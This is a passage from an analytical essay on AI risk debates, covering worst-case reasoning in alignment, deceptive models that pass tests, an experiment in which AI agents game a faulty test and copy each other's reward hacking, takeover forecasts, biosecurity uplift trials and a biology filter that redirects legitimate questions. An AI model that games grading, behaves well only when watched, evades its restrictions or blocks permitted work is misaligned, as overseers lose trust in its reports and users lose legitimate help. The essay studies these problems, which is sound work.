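Some people answered that they had already done something like it. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics can see which premise they reject, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's judgements, with no record of past cases to test them on.

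Others doubted that a model would help, for the reason Garrett gave. Whether a model predicts a catastrophe depends on whether it allows an AI to have a catastrophic option that nobody knows about. Charles Jones and other economists have since written models that include a risk of extinction, but they take the size of the risk as given.

The argument also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A security specialist would ask why it falls on the critic, since someone can show that a lock is bad by opening it, without forecasting how many burglars will do the same. But no one has a superhuman AI to examine, so the analogy works only for flaws that researchers can show in existing systems. In his reply to Christiano, Hanson wrote that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases in the agency literature should have to show it.

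By July 2026, Cowen was completely willing to accept forecasts of very powerful AI, as he said in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind (Cowen, 2026). He questioned the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), because he sees a continuum where others see a single threshold.

### What happened to Hanson's forecast

In the 2019 interview with Bergal for AI Impacts, Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He told TheBlaze that he was fairly sure it would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. Bergal (2019) noted that AI researchers typically said 50 years, and thought Hanson's longer timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI risk.

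Hanson distrusted the 50-year figure because people give confident answers to broad questions about the distant future but see more obstacles when they think about work they know well. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years and extrapolate from that. He noted that this would work only if the field kept progressing in much the same way.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

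Hanson had suggested tracking job automation as a measure of progress, and the change is visible there too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in November 2026. Human workers still did better on most projects, but a forecast of a century or more is now very hard to defend.

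Hanson's view of lumpiness has done better. Progress has been much faster than he expected, but it has come from a long series of models built by several closely matched companies. That is closer to his picture than to one project leaping ahead over a weekend, although it can't rule out a later leap.

Hanson's advice to wait depends on when powerful AI will arrive, though his argument about incentives doesn't, and he declines to give a date in the Quillette essay. He told AI Impacts that people should build up a research field only when the time needed to build it is about as long as the time until they need it. If training enough specialists takes ten years, someone who expects powerful AI in 150 years can wait, while someone who expects it in five is already late. By his own rule, the progress since 2019 is a strong reason to work on the problem now. AI systems are also now concrete enough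 to study, which they weren't when he gave the interview.

Yudkowsky's later position goes well beyond the advice in the dialogues. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. A designer can sensibly guard against an outcome without thinking it likely, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict this outcome, and that prediction needs evidence about probability as well as a list of things that could go wrong. As its title indicates, Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the case unproven.

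Hanson's recent interviews also show a difference in values. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he argues that people should think of AIs as their descendants, and that cultural evolution may be the greater danger to humanity. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human values would drift a long way even without AI. Someone could accept everything he says about incentives and still want to prevent a future he would tolerate.

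Christiano has become more worried too. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This resembles the first half of his 2019 scenario, but he now expects trouble much sooner.

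### How far the disagreement follows training

The two men's professions don't neatly explain their dispute. Hanson worked for years as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, and Yudkowsky, who writes in the voice of a security professional, is self-taught.

There is a wider gap between the fields, though. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, tried to explain it in an October talk hosted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025). The forecasts below come from a student-run report of the talk. Leading growth economists expected the world economy to grow by about 2% a year for the next century, and most were 90% confident that the rate would be between 1% and 4%. After a hundred years, the economy would be about seven times larger at 2% growth and about fifty times larger at 4%. Christiano,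 by contrast, gave a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of its energy, would exist by 2040.

Besiroglu thought economists trusted the steady growth since the Second World War, preferred simple models based on data they already had, and usually studied what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper. They were less used to asking what would happen if machines could do something entirely new.

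Yet he drew his own argument for explosive growth from economic theory. In the past, more people produced more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but it could restart if AI can replace human workers, because companies can build more AI. He noted that a $50,000 chip performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as the brain does, the chip could earn back its cost within a year, and the economy's capacity could double every year. Most of the disagreement is about whether software will reach that efficiency.

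Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to "weak links", the tasks that hold up production because nobody has automated them. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Coey cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may not be detectable until after 2100. An AI researcher can accept this economic reasoning but still reject the forecast because they expect machines to take over the last 10% as well.

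Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a report that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market, but had begun to take the possibility seriously and to worry that policymakers weren't ready.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a joint statement. They warned of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). In the opening, quoted by Newsday, they wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They called for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) read the statement as economists admitting that they were flying blind.

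Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which is close to the exception Hanson allowed in 2019. But the signatories were mainly concerned with jobs, wages and institutions, so signing the statement did not mean endorsing Yudkowsky's fears. They were also self-selected, so they are a poor guide to what most economists think.

The economist John Cochrane attacked the statement on a Cato Institute podcast, with arguments much like Hanson's. He said economists should identify a market failure before they call for regulation, and the signatories had only said that AI might do something. People had made aircraft safer by fixing problems as they found them, without a regulator telling Orville Wright where to put the flaps. With US unemployment at 4.1%, he saw no need to act before trouble appeared. His aircraft example assumes that people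 survive the early accidents and learn from them, and Yudkowsky disputes that this holds for advanced AI. The host listed Cowen, who had asked for a model three years earlier, among the statement's signatories.

Economists also disagree about the danger itself. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, posted questions about AI in October 2026. The economist Joshua Gans collected them with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence", with impressive abilities but poor general judgement, rather than superintelligence. He thinks the right regulations depend on which of the two they are producing.

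Roger Myerson, whose auction theory depends on the seller's prior, used economics to argue for caution in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says people must try to foresee AI's effects, because otherwise they might discover the harm too late to avert it. Cochrane is reassured that the steam engine and the tractor created new work for the people they displaced, but Myerson thinks this history may mislead. Motors replaced muscles and electricity helped people share information, so both made human intelligence more valuable, whereas AI can replace it. He expects fewer people to run large organisations, and warns that this concentration of power could weaken democratic institutions. He thinks the countries that adopt AI first need the most caution.

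## AI training: is anything searching for the flaw?

In the two-device example, worst-case reasoning was right on average once an attacker could choose the conditions. So whether worst-case reasoning suits an AI system depends partly on whether anything chooses the conditions the system meets. Users might choose them, since some want the system to misbehave. The system might choose them itself if it is misaligned. Some people also treat its training process as an opponent, which is the most disputed case.

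Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent scores the model on a batch of examples, calculates which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, makes those changes and repeats with another batch. The developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Many different sets of weights could earn the same score, and some might produce bad behaviour in situations the examples did not cover.

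### Reasons to assume the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume that something will go as badly as it can. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that they do this for several different reasons and often confuse those reasons. He wrote the essay after noticing that he had made this mistake himself.

One reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimising against you. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check each one for hidden dangers. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that all ten miss. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI is looking for one of them. In this situation, he thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right and that people need systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

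A bad outcome can also be likely without anyone searching for it, if most of the available outcomes are bad. Someone who draws a marble at random from a bag in which nine-tenths are black will probably get a black one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, similarly argues that training has more ways to arrive at an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims than at one that reliably shares them.

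A researcher may also want a solution that works as generally as possible. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message because a method that works under that assumption will also work when nobody does. Similarly, AI researchers may design a training method assuming they can't inspect a model's internal workings. They may well expect to have tools for that, but they want a method that works without them.

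The fourth reason concerns where effort does the most good. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, a little progress raises it in proportion to p(1 − p), where *p* is the current chance of catastrophe. That comes to 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0099 when *p* is 1%, so the same progress is worth about 25 times as much at 50%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy (p = 1%) and a 10% chance that it is hard (p = 50%). Work that helps only if the problem is hard is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and work that helps only if it is easy is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. She should therefore plan for the hard case even though she expects the easy one. By the same reasoning, someone who is nearly sure of catastrophe should work on cases better than the one they expect.

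Finally, many unlikely problems can add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 had an independent chance of 0.1%, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%, and it would be worth somebody's time to go through the list. (He adds a general point from his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, that people are usually too optimistic about their plans.)

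Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on cases where they do. Facing an opponent or drawing from a mostly bad set is a reason to expect things to go badly. Wanting a general solution or wanting to use one's effort well is only a reason to work on the bad cases.

The difference affects how a researcher can respond when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched. A researcher who wants a general solution can agree and keep working. One who says that most outcomes are bad has to dispute how common bad outcomes are. One who says that an AI is searching for the scenario can agree that it would be rare by chance, and the critic then has to show that there is no such search or that it would fail.

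### How common, or whether any exist

Shlegeris had caught himself mistakenly treating the training process as though it were a misaligned AI. A misaligned AI may look for gaps in its developers' precautions. If they close nine gaps out of ten and it can find the tenth, they have gained very little. Gradient descent doesn't search for ways to get a dangerous model past anyone. If ten kinds of dangerous model are equally likely to come out of training and the developers rule out nine, they have cut the risk by 90%.

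The risk from training depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, not on whether any exist, because a dangerous set of weights can't hurt anybody if no one ever produces it. Shlegeris says that if half of the models that training might find are safe, we have a 50% chance of surviving.

Testing complicates the calculation, even if nothing is working against the developer. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible training runs, 100 would produce a good model, 800 would produce one that misbehaves openly, and 100 would produce one that behaves well only while it thinks people are watching. If the developer tests each model and discards those that fail, 100 good models and 100 deceptive ones remain, so a model that passes has an even chance of being deceptive. With 900 good models, 90 that misbehave openly and 10 deceptive ones, the chance would be 10/910, or about 1.1%.

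The tests are equally good in both cases. They can't separate deceptive models from good ones, so the developer's risk depends on the ratio of deceptive to good models before testing. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio for real training runs, which is one reason people with similar technical knowledge disagree so widely about the danger.

### Pope's objection

In a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against applying the security mindset to training. He doubted that intuitions from computer security carry over to machine learning. Researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. They can also take the weight changes from one round of training and add them to another copy of the model. Pope thought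 that such odd results should make researchers wary of applying intuitions from any other field to machine learning.

Pope's main objection was that training usually involves no intelligent opponent. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. If a training technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the figure stays at 99%, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to get around the technique. He considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

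Pope accepted that users attack finished systems, and that chatbots which behave well in ordinary conversations often break their rules when given a clever prompt. But in those cases the user is doing the searching. ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its rules. Pope also thought an AI could have good values without being able to withstand every possible attack. Torture or starvation might make any decent person do something terrible, but we don't conclude that nobody is decent. Decent people try to stay out of such situations, and he thought it would be much easier to build an AI that does the same than one that nothing can corrupt.

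Pope also agreed that a bad enough failure in training would create an opponent, the misaligned AI. He wanted researchers to focus on not creating one, which he regarded as an ordinary, non-adversarial problem.

### Training as a search

One reader replied that training, even if neutral, is still a search through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well on the examples. Whoever chooses the examples and the scoring rule therefore has to ask what else would score well. The reader thought that most choices would miss the narrow target of an AI with good aims, and that people need the security mindset to choose well.

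Pope had joked that a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible. The reader, who lived with three small children, suggested he look into childproofing, which guards against a search without malice. A toddler does not want to drink bleach but will open every cupboard within reach, so the parents lock the one with the bleach. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about powerful AI in his dialogues.

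Pope answered that building an AI that doesn't exploit gaps in its instructions is exactly what researchers should be working on, and that they had made enormous progress. He cited experiments in which researchers gave the language model RoBERTa a small set of examples that fitted both a crude shortcut and a proper grammatical rule. Versions already trained on a lot of text were more likely to follow the rule. These results bear directly on how common bad outcomes are. But RoBERTa was far too weak to have plans about its own training, so the results can't rule out trouble with stronger models.

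The same reader also asked what would happen when a trained system could reason about the methods used to control it. A safeguard may work only because the system has never thought about it. Another commenter added that an AI agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to look for ways around any of its restrictions that blocked the goal. Pope and the first reader agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, but they disagreed about how often training would produce one.

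Pope is right that a training technique doesn't become less effective in the way a spam filter does, but it could still become less reliable for other reasons. Developers might use it on a much more capable model than the ones they tested it on. They might also keep changing the training until a model passes their tests, which favours any model that can pass, including a deceptive one.

It also matters what the 99% is a percentage of. If it means that one training run in 100 goes wrong, a developer can use averages to choose between techniques, and one that fails in 1% of runs is far better than one that fails in 10%. But someone deciding what to let a particular model do can't assume it came from one of the good runs. If the model could do permanent damage, they have good reason to ask what it would do if it were working against them. If the figure instead means that a single model behaves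 well in 99% of situations, its usefulness as a measure of safety depends on who chooses the situations.

### A failure once in a million uses

Suppose an AI system fails on average once in a million uses, and each use is independent. A person who uses it once has a 99.9999% chance of avoiding the failure and can usually ignore it. A company whose customers use it a billion times should expect about 1,000 failures. If each failure costs $100 to fix, the total is $100,000, or a hundredth of a cent per use.

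Now suppose someone wants the system to fail and can try ten million independent inputs. The chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%.

They would find nothing in only about one in 22,000 such searches. If the same input always causes the failure, they can then reuse that input as often as they like or publish it for others. They can also save most of the effort if they understand the system. Guesses a thousand times more likely to work than random ones would give them the same near-certainty after 10,000 tries.

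All three face the same system with the same failure rate. The single user can ignore the failure, the company can budget for it, and the rate hardly matters to the searcher, who can make enough attempts to find a failure anyway.

The same arithmetic limits what developers can learn from testing. If an AI fails on one input in a million, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in a million random tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure. (As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure put the rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.) Even then, the result covers only inputs like the ones they tested. An AI that could recognise a test, and behaved badly only outside tests, could pass all three million.

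It also matters whether failures are independent. Suppose people use a system a billion times a day, and every use fails on days when a certain kind of news event occurs. If the chance of that event is one in a million on any given day, the average is still 1,000 failures a day, but they would all come in rare batches of a billion. A company that had planned for 1,000 failures a day would seem well prepared until the event overwhelmed it.

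### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one try. This doesn't show whether it would be right again, or whether its mistakes are random or recur on the same questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure this with questions people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

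The researchers, who work at Google, found such questions by starting with mistakes that people had shared on social media and writing new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if a failure would strike people as absurd and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then added three variations on each question they used, which gave the exam 136 families of four, or 544 questions. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, they are keeping 432 of the questions private so that developers can't tailor models to them.

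*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a strict score that counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several attempts, all five could solve at least one version of every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. The weakest of the 18 models had a strict score of 18.6%.

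The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. This is better than random errors for most users, because the model is rarely wrong on most kinds of question. It also helps anyone who wants the model to fail, because a question it has got wrong once is a good one to try again. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

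The exam can't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. This selection may also affect the ranking. Of the five models used to choose the questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so newer Google and Anthropic models may face more questions that their predecessors got wrong. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores, and gives no figure for people who answered 16 times.

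It is also a poor guide to the worst case. Requiring 16 correct answers is much stricter than requiring one, but the researchers fixed the questions in advance and didn't adapt them to each model's replies. Faisal says they sampled each question six times, which makes 3,264 answers per model. A failure that occurs once in a million answers would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample that size. The models also worked without tools and answered one question at a time. Rojas notes that small errors can compound when an AI carries out a long task. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and errors were independent, a 23-step task would fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

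*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar gap on questions that nobody had chosen because AI does badly on them. It tested 21 models on several wordings of each problem in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had answered correctly in their original form. For one model the figure was 82%. Yet for the median model, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most of the other wordings for only 3.4% of problems. The ordinary score therefore predicted reasonably well how a model would do on a typical wording, but much less well how it would do if somebody could choose the wording to make it fail.

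### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests of a single model can also mislead when many copies work together, because one copy's failure may make other copies more likely to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, with each agent counted again in every new round.

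Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

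Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teams cheated more even in the first round, when 33% of agents cheated although the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Describing the reward therefore caused part of the apparent effect of working in a team, as an economist would expect.

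Catching the cheats helped less than one might hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. And even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

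The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, leaving 191 ordinary agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. That is about 57 agents. At the rate for lone agents, a network of this size would have had about 13 cheaters. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

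Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of neighbours. If cheating was easier on some problems, agents working on those problems would have had more cheating neighbours and more reason to cheat. The experiments with planted records are better evidence because Vaid changed what the agents saw while keeping the problems the same.

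The habit did not always last. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly among other agents. They can't show how often cheating spreads in real work, though, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. They also don't show a worst case, since no agent was trying to corrupt the others. In one experiment the cheater did recommend its method in the team chat, and this made no difference, but a determined attacker would probably send more than one message.

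The results also depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents. A single accepted cheat raised its rate of cheating from 44% to 96%, and that of a related model, gpt-5.6-terra, from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But by the rare-failure arithmetic, 84 clean results are too few to rule out a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5% in such cases. Which models cheat more may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's.

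## Biological misuse: average users and the most dangerous user

An AI that fails once in a million uses is safe enough for most people, but not against someone who searches for the failure. Rare users cause a similar problem. Most people who ask an AI model about biology are students, patients or researchers, but a very few may want a weapon. A company deciding whether to release a model may judge it harmless by how much it helps a typical user, but dangerous by how much it could help the most capable or determined user.

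### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of the first kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks modelled on a procedure that could be misused. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well the filters worked.

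Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, in advance so that they could not pick a more striking one later.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

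The other results suggest that AI helped a little. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users finished about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and AI users had higher completion rates on 21 of them. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

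Novices seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the work depends on seeing how someone does it.

The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the people who succeeded had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

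### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but no later trial seems to have tested novices in a physical laboratory. The newer evidence mostly covers computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming and found that the leading agents matched or exceeded human experts.

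These results don't show what a novice could do at a laboratory bench. Models were already beating experts on written tests in 2025, and the novices who used them still mostly failed. But *ABC-Bench* also reports that a laboratory robot carried out a routine procedure that a model had written for it. If robots can do more of the physical work, a lack of practical skill will protect us less than it did in the trial.

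### One user in a thousand

Suppose that one person in 1,000 would gain enormously from AI and everyone else would gain nothing. The chance that a group of 77 includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.999^77 ≈ 7.4%.

More than nine times in ten, then, the trial would contain nobody of the kind that matters most.

Including one person who succeeded only because of AI would have raised the AI group's success rate from 5.2% to 6.5%, still just below the rate for the group without AI. The researchers also could not have identified that person, because they could not see how the same person would have done without AI. They would have needed nearly a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra success per 1,000 people. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their upper limit of 2.6 applies to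 the average effect, and some individuals could gain far more.

If one in 1,000 users gains enormously from AI, a public product with a billion users has a million such people, though almost none of them want to hurt anyone. If one user in 100,000 does, and wanting to do harm is unrelated to how much a person gains from AI, ten people fit both descriptions. If people who want a weapon are ten times as likely as others to gain enormously, perhaps because they study harder and keep trying, the number is a hundred.

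Nobody knows the real figures. The trial estimates the effect on a typical novice, but the danger depends on how many people would both gain a lot and use what they gained to do harm.

An economist can accept all of this, because expected harm is an average that weights people by the damage they might do, so a handful of users can account for nearly all of it. The average effect on novices still helps estimate the danger from them. If ten novices a year each had one chance in 1,000 of making a weapon, multiplying their chances by 1.4 would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to 1.4%.

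Looking only at the most dangerous user can also mislead, because that user may not gain the most from AI. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by five. A novice's chance might rise from one in a million to five in a million, and an expert team's from 95% to 99%. The largest gains go to people in the middle, who can nearly do the work already, as on Yudkowsky's logistic curve. They may include experts in a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such experts may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they had recruited novices, so they could not compare them with people like these.

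### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to what its models can do, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Each is in effect a threat model. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to an outside summary, *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, and well-resourced teams that lack the rare specialists they would need.

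The people described in CB-1 are much like those in the trial, most of whom were undergraduates. The trial found no significant benefit, but Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, partly because they are newer than those tested in the trial. Anthropic also uses different evidence and doesn't wait for proof.

Anthropic had experts probe an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for dangerous help, ran two trials of how much it helped people, and gave it automated tests. *Section 2*, another outside summary, gives some of the results. People who used the model to write a laboratory plan made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used an older model, and nobody produced a complete plan. On a test of practical laboratory questions, the model scored 57% and experts scored 22%. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold.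 A company choosing safeguards has good reason to act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want before announcing that AI helps novices make weapons.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes its safety tests, bases this largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Their results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

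In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence, which came from two research exercises. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from an estimate of 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

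These exercises come closer to the most dangerous user than a trial of novices does, but they don't reach the worst case, because a determined team could spend months on a project instead of 16 hours.

The result also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer text, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A model that made a team several times faster without replacing its specialists might have crossed the old threshold but could remain below the new one.

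### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed it over. But he criticised the method, asking what score would have counted as crossing and describing such judgements as ultimately based on "vibes". He expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that these tests would reveal the change in advance.

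Steady progress on the steps of a project could produce a jump in how often the whole project succeeds. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70% a step it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. Someone who counted only finished projects would see almost nothing until late, even as scores on single steps climbed gradually.

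The trial with novices showed a mild version of this pattern, since AI users got further on nearly every step but did not complete the core tasks more often. Recording progress on each step should therefore give earlier warning. It could still miss a case where somebody later builds a tool that fixes the one step the model was bad at during the tests.

The tests also take a lot of human labour. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, discusses Anthropic's dependence on them. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than one from May 2026. Recruiting skilled people is slow and expensive, so a company that releases models every few weeks can run only a few of these tests on each. To allow for what the tests miss, the company can restrict a model before it reaches the threshold, but that also has drawbacks.

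### Blocking useful research

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, an automated filter called a classifier redirected almost all questions about biology to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people with no questions about biology.

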